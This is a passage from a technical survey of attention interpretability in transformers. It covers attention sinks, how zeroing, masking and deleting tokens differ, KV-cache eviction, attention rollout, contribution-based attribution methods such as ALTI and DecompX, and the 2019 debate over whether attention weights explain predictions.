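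The other piece of evidence comes from shrinking the first token's value vector step by step to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, while leaving its attention weight unchanged. On 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose steadily as the vector got shorter. This is good evidence that the sink's value vector matters despite being short, and against the idea that the sink only absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. But shrinking the vector removes both the part that opposes the other tokens and the part at right angles to them, so the experiment doesn't show which part matters.

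The part at right angles could act as a bias. Since the sink's projected value is nearly the same in every text and most positions give it a large weight, it adds a similar vector almost everywhere. Yoo and colleagues hold this view, and found that turning head outputs towards the sink's value raised accuracy on three tests by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The gains are small and come from a different model. Shrinking the opposing part and the right-angled part separately in Llama would test the two accounts more directly.

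### Gates and learned sink terms

A model can switch off a head by setting its output gate near zero, without sending the head's attention weight to a sink. A learned sink term in the softmax has a similar effect. It is equivalent to an extra token with a fixed score and a projected value of zero, which can receive weight without adding anything to the output.

The learned term can replace a resting place but not a bias or an opposing vector, because its value is zero. A gate with one number per head can't replace them either, since it changes only the length of the head's output. If models with these designs perform just as well without sinks, that would support the resting-place account. A gate for each entry of the head's output is less informative, because it can also change the output's direction.

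Models can do well with or without a sink. Peng and colleagues trained models with two methods that make the first token become a sink earlier, and both methods performed about as well as gated attention. In the diffusion models of *One Token Is Enough*, an added sink token raised scores, but gates helped only when the model was trained from scratch. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 31.6 on HellaSwag, 37.6 with gates and 40.4 with the extra token. When the researchers converted an existing 1.5-billion-parameter decoder into a diffusion model, gates lowered the score from 59.5 to 52.9, while the extra token raised it to 61.3. They suspect that adding the gates' new parameters to an already trained model makes it less stable.

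In a heatmap of an ordinary decoder, a bright first column hints that a head may be adding little to the output. Gating can remove this clue, because a gated head that adds almost nothing can have the same pattern of weights as an active one. In a model with a learned sink term, the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the weight the head has assigned to the sink. The heatmap doesn't show this shortfall if the software rescales each row before drawing it.

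## What happens when a token is removed

Another way to measure how much a token matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. Researchers use the word "remove" for three operations: setting the token's value to zero, masking the token so that its weight goes to other tokens, and deleting it from the text. These operations can produce opposite rankings of the same tokens.

### Zeroing, masking and deleting

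For a single head and query position, let α_j be token j's attention weight, f_j its projected value and o the head's output. Zeroing token j sets f_j to zero and leaves all the attention weights unchanged, so o loses exactly the token's contribution vector, α_j f_j.

Masking gives the token a weight of zero, as a decoder does for later tokens, and the softmax divides every other weight by 1 − α_j so that the weights still sum to 1. The new output is

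o_masked = (o − α_j f_j) / (1 − α_j)

Subtracting o from both sides gives the change:

o_masked − o = α_j (o − f_j) / (1 − α_j)

The formula requires a weight below 1. In a decoder, every earlier token meets this condition because the current token always gets some weight, as *PeekKV* (2026) notes.

Deleting a token removes it from the text before the model runs. The tokens after it shift one position earlier, and from the second layer on, the other tokens' vectors lack any information they would have received from it. Masking a token for every query position, in every head and layer, has almost the same effect, except that the later tokens keep their original positions.

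This table shows zeroing and masking for head 1 of the worked example, where the output is 0.475:

| Token | Weight | Value | Output after zeroing | Change | Output after masking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.395 | −0.08 | 1.975 | +1.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.175 | −0.30 | 0.206 | −0.27 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.380 | −0.095 | 0.400 | −0.075 |

A contributes little but holds attention weight that would otherwise go to B and C, so zeroing it has the smallest effect and masking it has by far the largest.

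Masking a token changes the head's output by the difference between that output and the token's value, multiplied by α_j / (1 − α_j). This factor is 4 at a weight of 0.8 and 19 at a weight of 0.95. If the value equals the output, masking the token changes nothing, even at a weight of 0.9. Attention sinks are risky to mask because their weights are high. In the earlier example of a sink with a weight of 0.95, the head's output had a length of at most 0.145. If the other values, all of length 1, point the same way, masking the sink lengthens the output to 1.

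The choice of zero point changes the zeroing effect but not the masking effect, which depends only on the difference between o and f_j. In the earlier version of head 1 with 1 added to every value, zeroing A changes the output by −0.405 instead of 0.395. Masking A changes it by 1.975 in both versions.

Masking compares the output with one particular alternative, in which the other tokens take over the removed token's weight in proportion to their existing weights, so it isn't necessarily the correct measure of a contribution. For example, A's effect would shrink if B and C had values near 0.1, even though A itself would be unchanged.

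Masking effects also don't add up. *DropKV* (2026) extends the formula to a set J of tokens with total weight P:

o_masked − o = Σ_{j in J} α_j (o − f_j) / (1 − P)

Masking both A and B leaves only C, so the output rises by 1.425, from 0.475 to 1.9. The effects of masking A and B separately add up to only 1.23. The effects of zeroing, by contrast, add up within a layer because each one subtracts a fixed vector.

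### Zeroing ranked tokens in four language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone used zeroing to compare scores in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For each head, they averaged a token's score over its own position and all later ones. They ranked the tokens and set the projected values of the top or bottom fraction to zero in every layer, so changes in each layer carried through to the next. The texts came from GSM8K and FineWeb-Edu and had at most 512 tokens.

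If a score ranks tokens well, removing the highest-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should raise it very little. Raw attention weights did worst on both measures. Multiplying them by the length of the projected value helped, and dividing the result by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more. The absolute projection share, which also takes direction into account, did best, and adding direction brought the largest improvement.

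Accuracy tests on Llama-3.1-8B, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), gave a similar result. Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed the lowest-ranked tokens, and the model kept its original accuracy up to higher removal rates when they ranked tokens by projection share.

There were some exceptions. In DeepSeek-7B on FineWeb-Edu, removing the top-ranked tokens first gave the attention-weight curve a different shape, though the usual order soon returned. Ranking tokens across all layers at once, instead of within each layer, made the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B erratic. Projection shares still did better in most cases, but by a smaller margin.

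In the main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also kept attention sinks in place, because they wanted to measure the influence of meaningful content. They counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the start marker was above 0.95. When they allowed sinks to be removed, ranking by attention weight put the sinks first, and the models collapsed immediately. Ranking by projection share caused a much smoother decline.

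Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the collapse as proof that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens. But in this test, a larger rise in perplexity after removing the top-ranked tokens means a better score, so attention weights did better. The models evidently depend on their sinks, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found when they shrank the first token's value. The projection share is better at finding content that matters, but the test doesn't show that it's better at finding everything the computation depends on.

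Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the scores ranked some of them low. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens therefore damaged this model early, while the models with a single sink remained stable.

### Whether zeroing favours scores built from values

For one head and one position, value-weighted attention is the length of the change in the head's output when a token's value vector is set to zero. The projection share measures the part of that change that lies along the output. Raw attention weights leave out the value vector, so they are at a disadvantage in this test.

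The comparison between length and direction is fairer. Value-weighted attention measures the size of the immediate change exactly, so it should have done best if only size mattered. Projection shares did better, which suggests that changes along the output's direction matter more to later layers than changes at right angles to it. None of the paper's variants masks tokens, so we don't know whether this ranking would hold if the other tokens took over the removed token's attention weight.

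*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which uses zeroing to score a token directly. The method sets the token's value vector to zero in a layer, keeps the attention weights, and measures how far the vectors at other positions move. Unlike value-weighted attention, it includes the effects of the residual stream, the normalisation and the feed-forward layer. It is much slower because it needs a separate calculation for every token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports that Value Zeroing took 45.2 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, while attention weights took 0.31 seconds.

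Huang and Chan also compared scores by removing words from the input, which gives no built-in advantage to scores based on values. They removed the highest-scoring tokens first, in steps of 5 percent, and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. This table gives the average over two sentiment tests and BoolQ, where higher is better:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, last layer | 0.276 | 0.302 |
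| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Contribution along the gradient | 0.284 | 0.270 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 |

The third score is a version of Huang and Chan's own method. It multiplies the attention weight by the value vector, as a contribution vector does, but measures the result along the gradient of the answer's score instead of along the layer's output. Both value-based scores were slightly better than raw weights in Llama, but in Mistral raw weights were the best of all the methods tested. Huang and Chan didn't test the projection share, so these results don't contradict those from zeroing. They show that raw weights can be competitive when the test removes words instead of values.

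A second test by Huang and Chan separates the effect of a token's content from the effect of shifting weights. They set the embeddings of randomly chosen words to zero, with probabilities based on each word's score, and ran the model with either recomputed or saved attention weights. When they kept the high-scoring words, the best method's lead over raw attention was 0.011 to 0.015 with saved weights and 0.006 to 0.012 with recomputed weights, on a scale where 1 means the predictions are fully preserved. Raw attention thus looks slightly worse with saved weights, but the difference is tiny. In Llama-3.1-70B with recomputed weights, raw attention had the best average on this test, 0.619.

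Changing the input also causes problems, because the altered text can be unlike anything in the model's training. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced prepositions and other function words with line breaks. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances from the predicted word, but in a one-billion-parameter Llama model it did so at none. However, the estimated damage varied up to twofold between runs with identical settings, and a line break also carries meaning.

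### Evicting tokens from the cache

While a decoder generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, so many methods save memory by evicting the entries that seem least important. According to *MomentKV* (2026), these methods differ in how they score tokens, but all rescale the attention weights over the tokens that remain. Evicting a token therefore has the same effect as masking it permanently, rather than zeroing it.

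Early methods kept the tokens with the largest attention weights. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score Is Not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator in KV Cache Reduction*, multiplied each weight by the length of the token's value vector, which is the vector's distance from zero. In head 1, this rule would evict A first because A has the shortest weighted value, but evicting A would cause the largest error of any single eviction. Ranking by weight alone would evict C, which would cause the smallest error.

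Later methods calculate the error itself. *CAOTE* (2025) uses the exact change in the attention output as its eviction score and can combine this score with methods based on attention weights. *DropKV*, *PeekKV* and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) all derive the masking formula for a single token. The Monte Carlo paper measures the change in the residual stream, after the output matrix, and concludes that a token is important only if its weight is non-negligible and its value differs from the current output.

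The agreement among these papers shows that when the goal is to keep a head's output unchanged, the relevant quantity is the distance between a token's value vector and the output, not the length of the value vector. The agreement is not independent evidence for the formula, which follows from the softmax.

There is still a good argument for using weights alone. Suppose the evicted tokens have a total weight of ε. Let o_R be the output after eviction and o_E the output that the evicted tokens would give on their own, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The original output is (1 − ε) o_R + ε o_E, so the change is

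o_R − o = ε (o_R − o_E)

If no value vector is longer than C, this change has length at most 2εC. *ForesightKV* (2026) derives a similar bound, proportional to the evicted weight, and concludes that a good method should remove as little attention weight as possible.

A small attention weight shows that a token is safe to evict, provided the values aren't too long, but a large weight doesn't show that a token matters. With C = 2 in head 1, the bound guarantees that evicting token C changes the output by no more than 0.2, and the actual change is 0.075. For token A, the bound allows a change of up to 3.2, but evicting A would change nothing if its value happened to equal the output. This helps to explain why attention weights can be useful for managing a cache but misleading in a heatmap, where readers look mainly at the largest weights.

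A cache must also serve queries that the model hasn't computed yet. *ValueDiff* (2026) handles this by assuming that future attention will be spread evenly over all n tokens. The masking formula then becomes

o_masked − o = (v̄ − v_j) / (n − 1)

where v̄ is the average value vector. The safest token to evict is the one whose value lies closest to the average, whatever weight it has received so far. The assumption is poor for heads with a strong sink, and the method is meant for models that suppress sinks, where attention tends to be flatter.

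### Pruning image tokens

Models that answer questions about images can have hundreds of image tokens, and pruning most of them saves a lot of computation. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, masked image tokens in different layers of LLaVA-v1.5 7B, which uses 576 of them per image. They also tried moving all of the weight on the image to a single, randomly chosen image token. This table gives accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about photographs:

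| Change | Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.95 |
| Mask the most attended 10% of image tokens | 1–2 | 62.0 |
| Mask all image tokens | 1–2 | 57.41 |
| Move all image weight to one image token | 1–2 | 61.98 |
| Mask the most attended 10% of image tokens | 9–15 | 54.09 |
| Mask the least attended 10% of image tokens | 9–15 | 61.93 |

In the first two layers, at least one image token must remain to receive the attention weight, but the content of any particular image token doesn't matter. If all of them are masked, their weight goes to text tokens. Fan and colleagues found that image and text tokens have very different value vectors in the first layer, so by the masking formula this shift should change the output a lot. From the second to the seventh layer, the value vectors are more alike, and tokens from the model's instructions can take over the weight with almost no loss.

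In layers 9 to 15, attention weights are a much better guide to which tokens matter. Masking the most attended tokens lowers accuracy by almost 8 points, while masking the least attended ones barely lowers it. Moving all the weight to one image token no longer helps, and accuracy falls to 49.42, below the 51.73 reached when all image tokens are masked. How informative an attention heatmap is therefore depends on the layer, and in some layers it can be nearly useless.

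Even in the middle layers, including the values improves the choice of tokens. Fan and colleagues scored each image token by how much the attention output at the last input position changed when they set the token's weight to zero. Their formula doesn't rescale the other weights, so the change is the token's contribution vector. Keeping an average of about ten tokens by this score gave 61.3 on GQA, compared with 60.3 for keeping the ten tokens that received the most attention from the last text token. On MM-Vet, which asks for longer answers, the scores were 31.9 and 25.4. This comparison is less one-sided than the zeroing tests, because the pruned model drops the tokens entirely. However, the value-based method could keep more tokens for some images than for others, while the attention-based method always kept ten.

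The effect also depends on which tokens take over the weight. Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of image sinks to attract less attention but left their values unchanged. In four models, most of the freed weight went back to the main text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. The image sinks' short values point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's value, so moving weight from one to the other hardly affects the output. When they instead forced the freed weight onto the rest of the image, attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times. Accuracy stayed the same, but the model's predictions changed more than they had with the key edit.

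## From one layer's sum to the model's prediction

The sum over heads and tokens accounts exactly for what one attention layer adds at one position. People who look at a heatmap usually want to know which words led the model to its answer, but they can't work that out from one layer's sum. By the later layers, each position's vector contains information from other words, much of that vector has bypassed attention through the residual stream, and normalisation and feed-forward layers have changed what attention added.

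### A position is not a word

The contribution vector for position j depends on x_j, the vector at that position. After the first layer, x_j also contains information that heads in earlier layers have moved there from other positions, so a contribution from position j does not necessarily come from the token at position j.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. In a heatmap this would look like noise. But an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and added information about Zambia at the position of "a". The heatmap shows the right position, but the relevant information there came from another word.

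### How much bypasses attention

The layer adds its attention output to the residual stream, so the old vector at each position carries on past the layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of the result comes from other positions. They split the output of the whole attention block (attention, residual stream and the normalisation that follows) into one vector from the other positions and one from the position itself, leaving out the constant bias. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

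r = ‖from other positions‖ / (‖from other positions‖ + ‖from the position itself‖)

This table gives the average ratio, in percent, over 992 Wikipedia sequences. The rows differ in which parts of the block they include and in whether they use attention weights or the lengths of vectors:

| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, by length | 85.2 | 84.4 |
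| Attention weights, with half assigned to the residual stream | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Attention and residual stream, by length | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Attention, residual stream and normalisation, by length | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Less than a fifth of a token's output from the full block comes from other positions, even though they receive almost all of the attention weight. This is mainly because the attention output is a much shorter vector than the one already in the residual stream. In BERT-base, the share from other positions ranges from 1.3 to 61.3 percent across tokens and layers. It tends to be lower in larger models, at 37 percent in the smallest BERT and 15 percent in BERT-large.

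All 32 models in this study were masked language models. Most of their input tokens are not masked, so at most positions the model only has to reproduce the token already there. Kobayashi and colleagues consider a low mixing ratio natural for that task, and they found more mixing at masked positions in the middle and later layers. Decoders such as Llama and GPT predict the next token at every position, so these figures may not carry over to them.

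Even if each layer mixes in only a small share from other tokens, these shares can accumulate across layers. If we treat the lengths as proportions and BERT-base keeps 81.2 percent at each of its 12 layers, only about 8 percent of the final vector (0.812 to the 12th power) has stayed at its own position throughout. This estimate is rough because lengths are not true shares of a sum. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work that found heavy mixing in BERT but could still identify the original token from later vectors with high accuracy. Both can be true because a vector can contain enough information to identify its own token and also a lot of information about others.

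### Normalisation and feed-forward layers

Layer normalisation is easy to include in the sum, and the distance score includes it. Feed-forward layers are harder to include because they apply a non-linear function. Suppose one unit of such a layer receives 3 from token A and −2 from token B, and replaces negative totals with zero. Its output is 1. Applying the same function to each token's contribution separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

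Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divide the output using integrated gradients, a method that averages a function's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of zero and a function g for which g(0) = 0, a token that supplies x_j of a total input s receives

x_j × g(s) / s

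In the example, A is credited with 3 and B with −2, which add up to the unit's output of 1. If the unit had received 2 from A and −3 from B, its output would have been zero and both tokens would have been credited with zero, even though the output without B would have been 2. The shares add up to the output, but as with attention, they don't predict what would happen if a token were absent.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each component changes the map of token contributions, using 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. Feed-forward layers changed the maps by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation changed them by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. Some of the pairs that feed-forward layers strengthened most were pieces of the same word or words in the same fixed expression.

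Much of this change disappears within the same block. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward layer is more than twice as long as the one the layer adds. The feed-forward output also has a few very large entries, and the normalisation that follows tends to have small gains for those entries. When the researchers ignored the 1 percent of entries with the smallest gains, the average change from the feed-forward layers fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

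Leaving out the feed-forward layers may therefore change the overall ranking of tokens only slightly. But a rank correlation over a whole map can stay high even when a few contributions that matter for the answer change a lot.

### Attention rollout

The simplest way to connect the layers uses only attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over the heads of each layer to get a table A, then mix it in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual stream:

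Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Attention rollout multiplies these tables from the last layer, L, down to the first:

R = Â_L × Â_(L−1) × … × Â_1

Each entry of R is the sum of the scores of all paths from an input token to a final position, where a path's score is the product of the weights along it. Suppose a text has two tokens, the first position attends only to itself, and the second gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2. Halving these weights gives 0.4 and 0.05. The first token's rollout score at the second position is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43, whereas a heatmap of layer 2 would show 0.1.

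Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from each token to the final position. They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They estimated each token's importance by replacing the token with an "unknown" marker and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but raw weights from the first layer, where positions have not yet mixed, reached 0.69.

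The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that these tests compared rollout and flow only with raw attention, and that none used a benchmark whose relevance scores were independent of the network.

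A more basic problem in decoders is that rollout favours early tokens, since more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this and recommend correcting for it before applying rollout. Attention sinks make this bias worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token gets 71 percent of the attention on average, which rollout halves to about 35 percent. Weight that reaches the first position stays there, because that position attends only to itself. If every layer had the average weight, rollout would assign the first token about 99 percent after ten layers, whatever its value vectors contained.

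### Chaining contributions instead of weights

A natural improvement is to keep the chain but replace the weights with contributions. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, did this with the lengths of contribution vectors, adding the other parts of the layer one at a time. They fine-tuned BERT-base for film-review sentiment (SST-2), for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and for detecting hate speech (HateXplain). This table gives the rank correlation between each chained score and a gradient-based measure of importance:

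| Score in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weight, with half for the residual stream | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weight, with the measured share for the residual stream | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Length | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Length, with the residual stream | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
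| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Rollout's equal split is evidently a poor estimate for these models. Using the measured share for the residual stream instead improves the score, and using vector lengths improves it more. Including more of the layer doesn't always help, though. Adding only the first normalisation lowers the score sharply, because BERT's two normalisations have unusually large gains that partly cancel, and stopping after the first leaves the lengths distorted. GlobEnc omits the direct effect of the feed-forward layer.

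Ferrando and colleagues chained their distance score instead, under the name ALTI. For BERT they deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted answer fell, averaged over deletions of up to half the text. A larger drop is better:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
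| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI did best on all four, and also when the researchers kept only the top tokens. Most of the gain came from using distance instead of length. On SST-2, chained lengths that included the first normalisation scored 0.134, while chained distances scored 0.300 with ordinary Euclidean distance and 0.317 with absolute values. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference. The collapse in the GlobEnc experiments therefore seems to come from using length at that point in the layer, rather than from measuring there at all.

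The two groups also judged success differently. GlobEnc agreed well with gradients, but when tokens were deleted, integrated gradients did better than GlobEnc on three of the four datasets. Agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that either is right. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report these along with the method's scores.

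### Carrying vectors through the model

ALTI and GlobEnc reduce each vector to a non-negative number before multiplying the layers together, so they can't show when contributions cancel. If a word reaches the final position by two routes, one supplying (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), its total contribution is zero, but rollout with lengths would add two positive scores.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the vectors. At every layer, they write the vector at position i as a sum with one part for each word k of the input:

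x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k)

The next attention layer multiplies each part by the same matrices and saved attention weights, and adds the parts that belong to the same word. For the feed-forward layers, DecompX multiplies each part by g(s)/s, the same factor given by the integral above. The vector at [CLS] finally passes through the classifier, which gives every word a positive or negative score for each possible answer. ALTI and GlobEnc leave the classifier out, so they can't distinguish a word that supports an answer from a word that opposes it.

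The scores add up to the model's output only if they include the biases. DecompX divides each bias among the words in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and each word's part. Choosing how to divide the biases is the zero-point problem again, and it recurs in every layer. Modarressi and colleagues call their rule justifiable but say that others are possible. They report that DecompX consistently beat gradient-based methods and earlier vector-based ones in standard tests of faithfulness.

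When a model writes a long answer, its earlier output becomes part of the input for later tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, chain scores across these steps. Their graph connects each generated token to the prompt and to the tokens generated before it. Suppose an answer gets 80 percent of its score from an intermediate step, and that step gets 90 percent of its score from a fact in the prompt. The fact then contributes 72 percent of the answer's score through that step. A method that counts only direct links to the prompt would miss this contribution.

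On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding this chain improved existing attribution methods by up to 40 percent on average. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, as rollout does, because they expect negative scores to become unstable as they pass through the graph. DecompX instead keeps the scores' signs. Walker and Ewetz describe their graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

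### Direct logit attribution

For a decoder, there is a simpler way to connect a contribution vector to the answer. The model predicts the next token by normalising the final vector at the last position and taking its dot product with an output vector u_w for each word w in the vocabulary. The result is the word's logit, its score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, each contribution vector at the last position directly supplies its own part of the logit. For a model with RMSNorm, that part is

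(α_ij^h f^h(x_j) / ρ) · (γ ⊙ u_w)

where ρ is the root mean square of the final vector's entries and γ is the learned gain. This is direct logit attribution. Together with the parts from the starting embedding, the feed-forward layers and any biases, these scores add up to the logit. To see why a model chose one word over another, we can use the difference between their output vectors in place of u_w.

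In an invented example, a decoder completes "The capital of France is", and the direction (0, 1) favours "Paris" over "Rome". One attention layer adds these vectors at the last position:

- From "The", with length 4: (4, 0) · (0, 1) = 0
- From "France", with length 0.5: (0, 0.5) · (0, 1) = 0.5

If everything else in the stream adds (0, −0.3), the total is 0.2 and the model predicts "Paris". Removing the short vector from "France" would lower the total to −0.3 and change the prediction to "Rome", while removing the long vector from "The" would leave the prediction unchanged. Value-weighted attention would still give "The" eight times the score of "France", because it measures only the vectors' lengths. Mixing ratios also compare lengths, so the low ratios in BERT don't show that attention has little influence on the answer.

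The projection share uses the direction of the layer's own output, which may have little to do with the choice between two words. Direct logit attribution uses the direction that the prediction depends on, but it covers only direct effects. A contribution at an earlier position scores zero, even if a later head moves it to the last position. A contribution from an early layer can also act mainly by changing what later layers do. The gradient-based score that Huang and Chan tested includes these indirect effects, but only as a linear approximation.

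The formula also holds ρ fixed, so it misses that the long vector from "The" makes the prediction much less certain, though it doesn't change which word is more likely. With "The" included, the final vector is (4, 0.2) and ρ is 2.83, so the normalised preference for "Paris" is 0.07. Without it, ρ is 0.14 and the preference is 1.41. If these were the only two words, removing the vector from "The" would raise the probability of "Paris" from 52 to 80 percent.

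### Why the head attended there

DecompX, direct logit attribution and attribution graphs all treat the attention weights as fixed. Researchers use attribution graphs to trace a prediction through a model's internal features. Each feature is a direction in the model's vectors that a separately trained model has picked out, usually because it seems to represent something recognisable, such as "Zambian". The graph's edges show how much each feature adds to later ones. Fixing the weights makes attention linear, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. The graph can then show that information moved from "a" to "Ivory", but not why the head gave "a" a weight of 0.87.

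Luger and colleagues address this gap by splitting the attention score itself. If the query position's vector is a sum of features p_a and the source position's vector is a sum of features r_b, then without biases or position-dependent rotation the score is

s_ij^h = Σ_a Σ_b p_a W_Q^h (W_K^h)ᵀ r_bᵀ / √d_h

Each term comes from a pair of features, one at each position. In practice, the features only approximate the vectors, so part of the score can remain unexplained.

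For the weight from "Ivory" to "a", the top pair was an Ivory Coast feature at the query position and a Zambian feature at the source position. To check this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results fit a head that links a place with something that doesn't belong to it, but this can't fully explain the original 0.87, because the median for the other countries was lower.

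The result was clearer in a more controlled test, which used 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was not. In 98 percent of these sentences, the head's attention weight from the country's name to the foreign city was larger than its weight to any of the country's own cities. On ordinary text, however, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern.

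Explaining one weight also may not reveal the rule that the head follows. For example, another head joins the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

The softmax makes each weight depend on the other tokens' scores, so explaining a weight means explaining those scores too. Luger and colleagues have so far studied one pair of positions at a time, and they note that this can't reveal a head that attends to one kind of token when it is present and otherwise to another kind.

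## What attention weights can and cannot explain

People who explain a prediction with an attention heatmap usually rely on an inference with three steps:

1. The token has a large attention weight, so it contributes a lot to the head's output.
2. It contributes a lot to the head's output, so it contributes a lot to the layer's output.
3. It contributes a lot to the layer's output, so it was important for the prediction.

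Each step can fail on its own. In head 1 of the worked example, token A has 80 percent of the weight but supplies only 17 percent of the output. The same thing happens in real models with BERT's [SEP] token and many attention sinks. Token B contributes most to head 1, but once we add head 2, B's total vector is the shortest of the three. In the example about the capital of France, "The" adds the longest vector to the layer without affecting whether the model prefers "Paris" or "Rome". The third step is also weak in real models because positions mix information from several words, and later layers can amplify or cancel what attention adds.

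### The dispute of 2019

Researchers began to argue about this inference a year before Kobayashi and colleagues measured projected values in BERT. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text word by word in both directions and produces a vector h_t for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a linear layer turns the average into a prediction.

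They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, the mean τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and the mean τ between weights and the effect of leaving out one word at a time ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. For film reviews, τ with gradients was 0.37, so the two measures put about 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

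With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the mean τ with gradients was much higher, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of this increase follows from Jain and Wallace's choice to hold the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. In the simple encoder, a word affects the output only through its own vector, so its gradient is its attention weight times another factor. In a BiLSTM, each word also affects the vectors at other positions, so its gradient also depends on the attention weights at those positions.

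To test whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was the hospital records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words decide these cases.

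A little algebra shows why alternatives can be so easy to find. Leaving out the bias, the score behind a yes-or-no prediction is

θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t)

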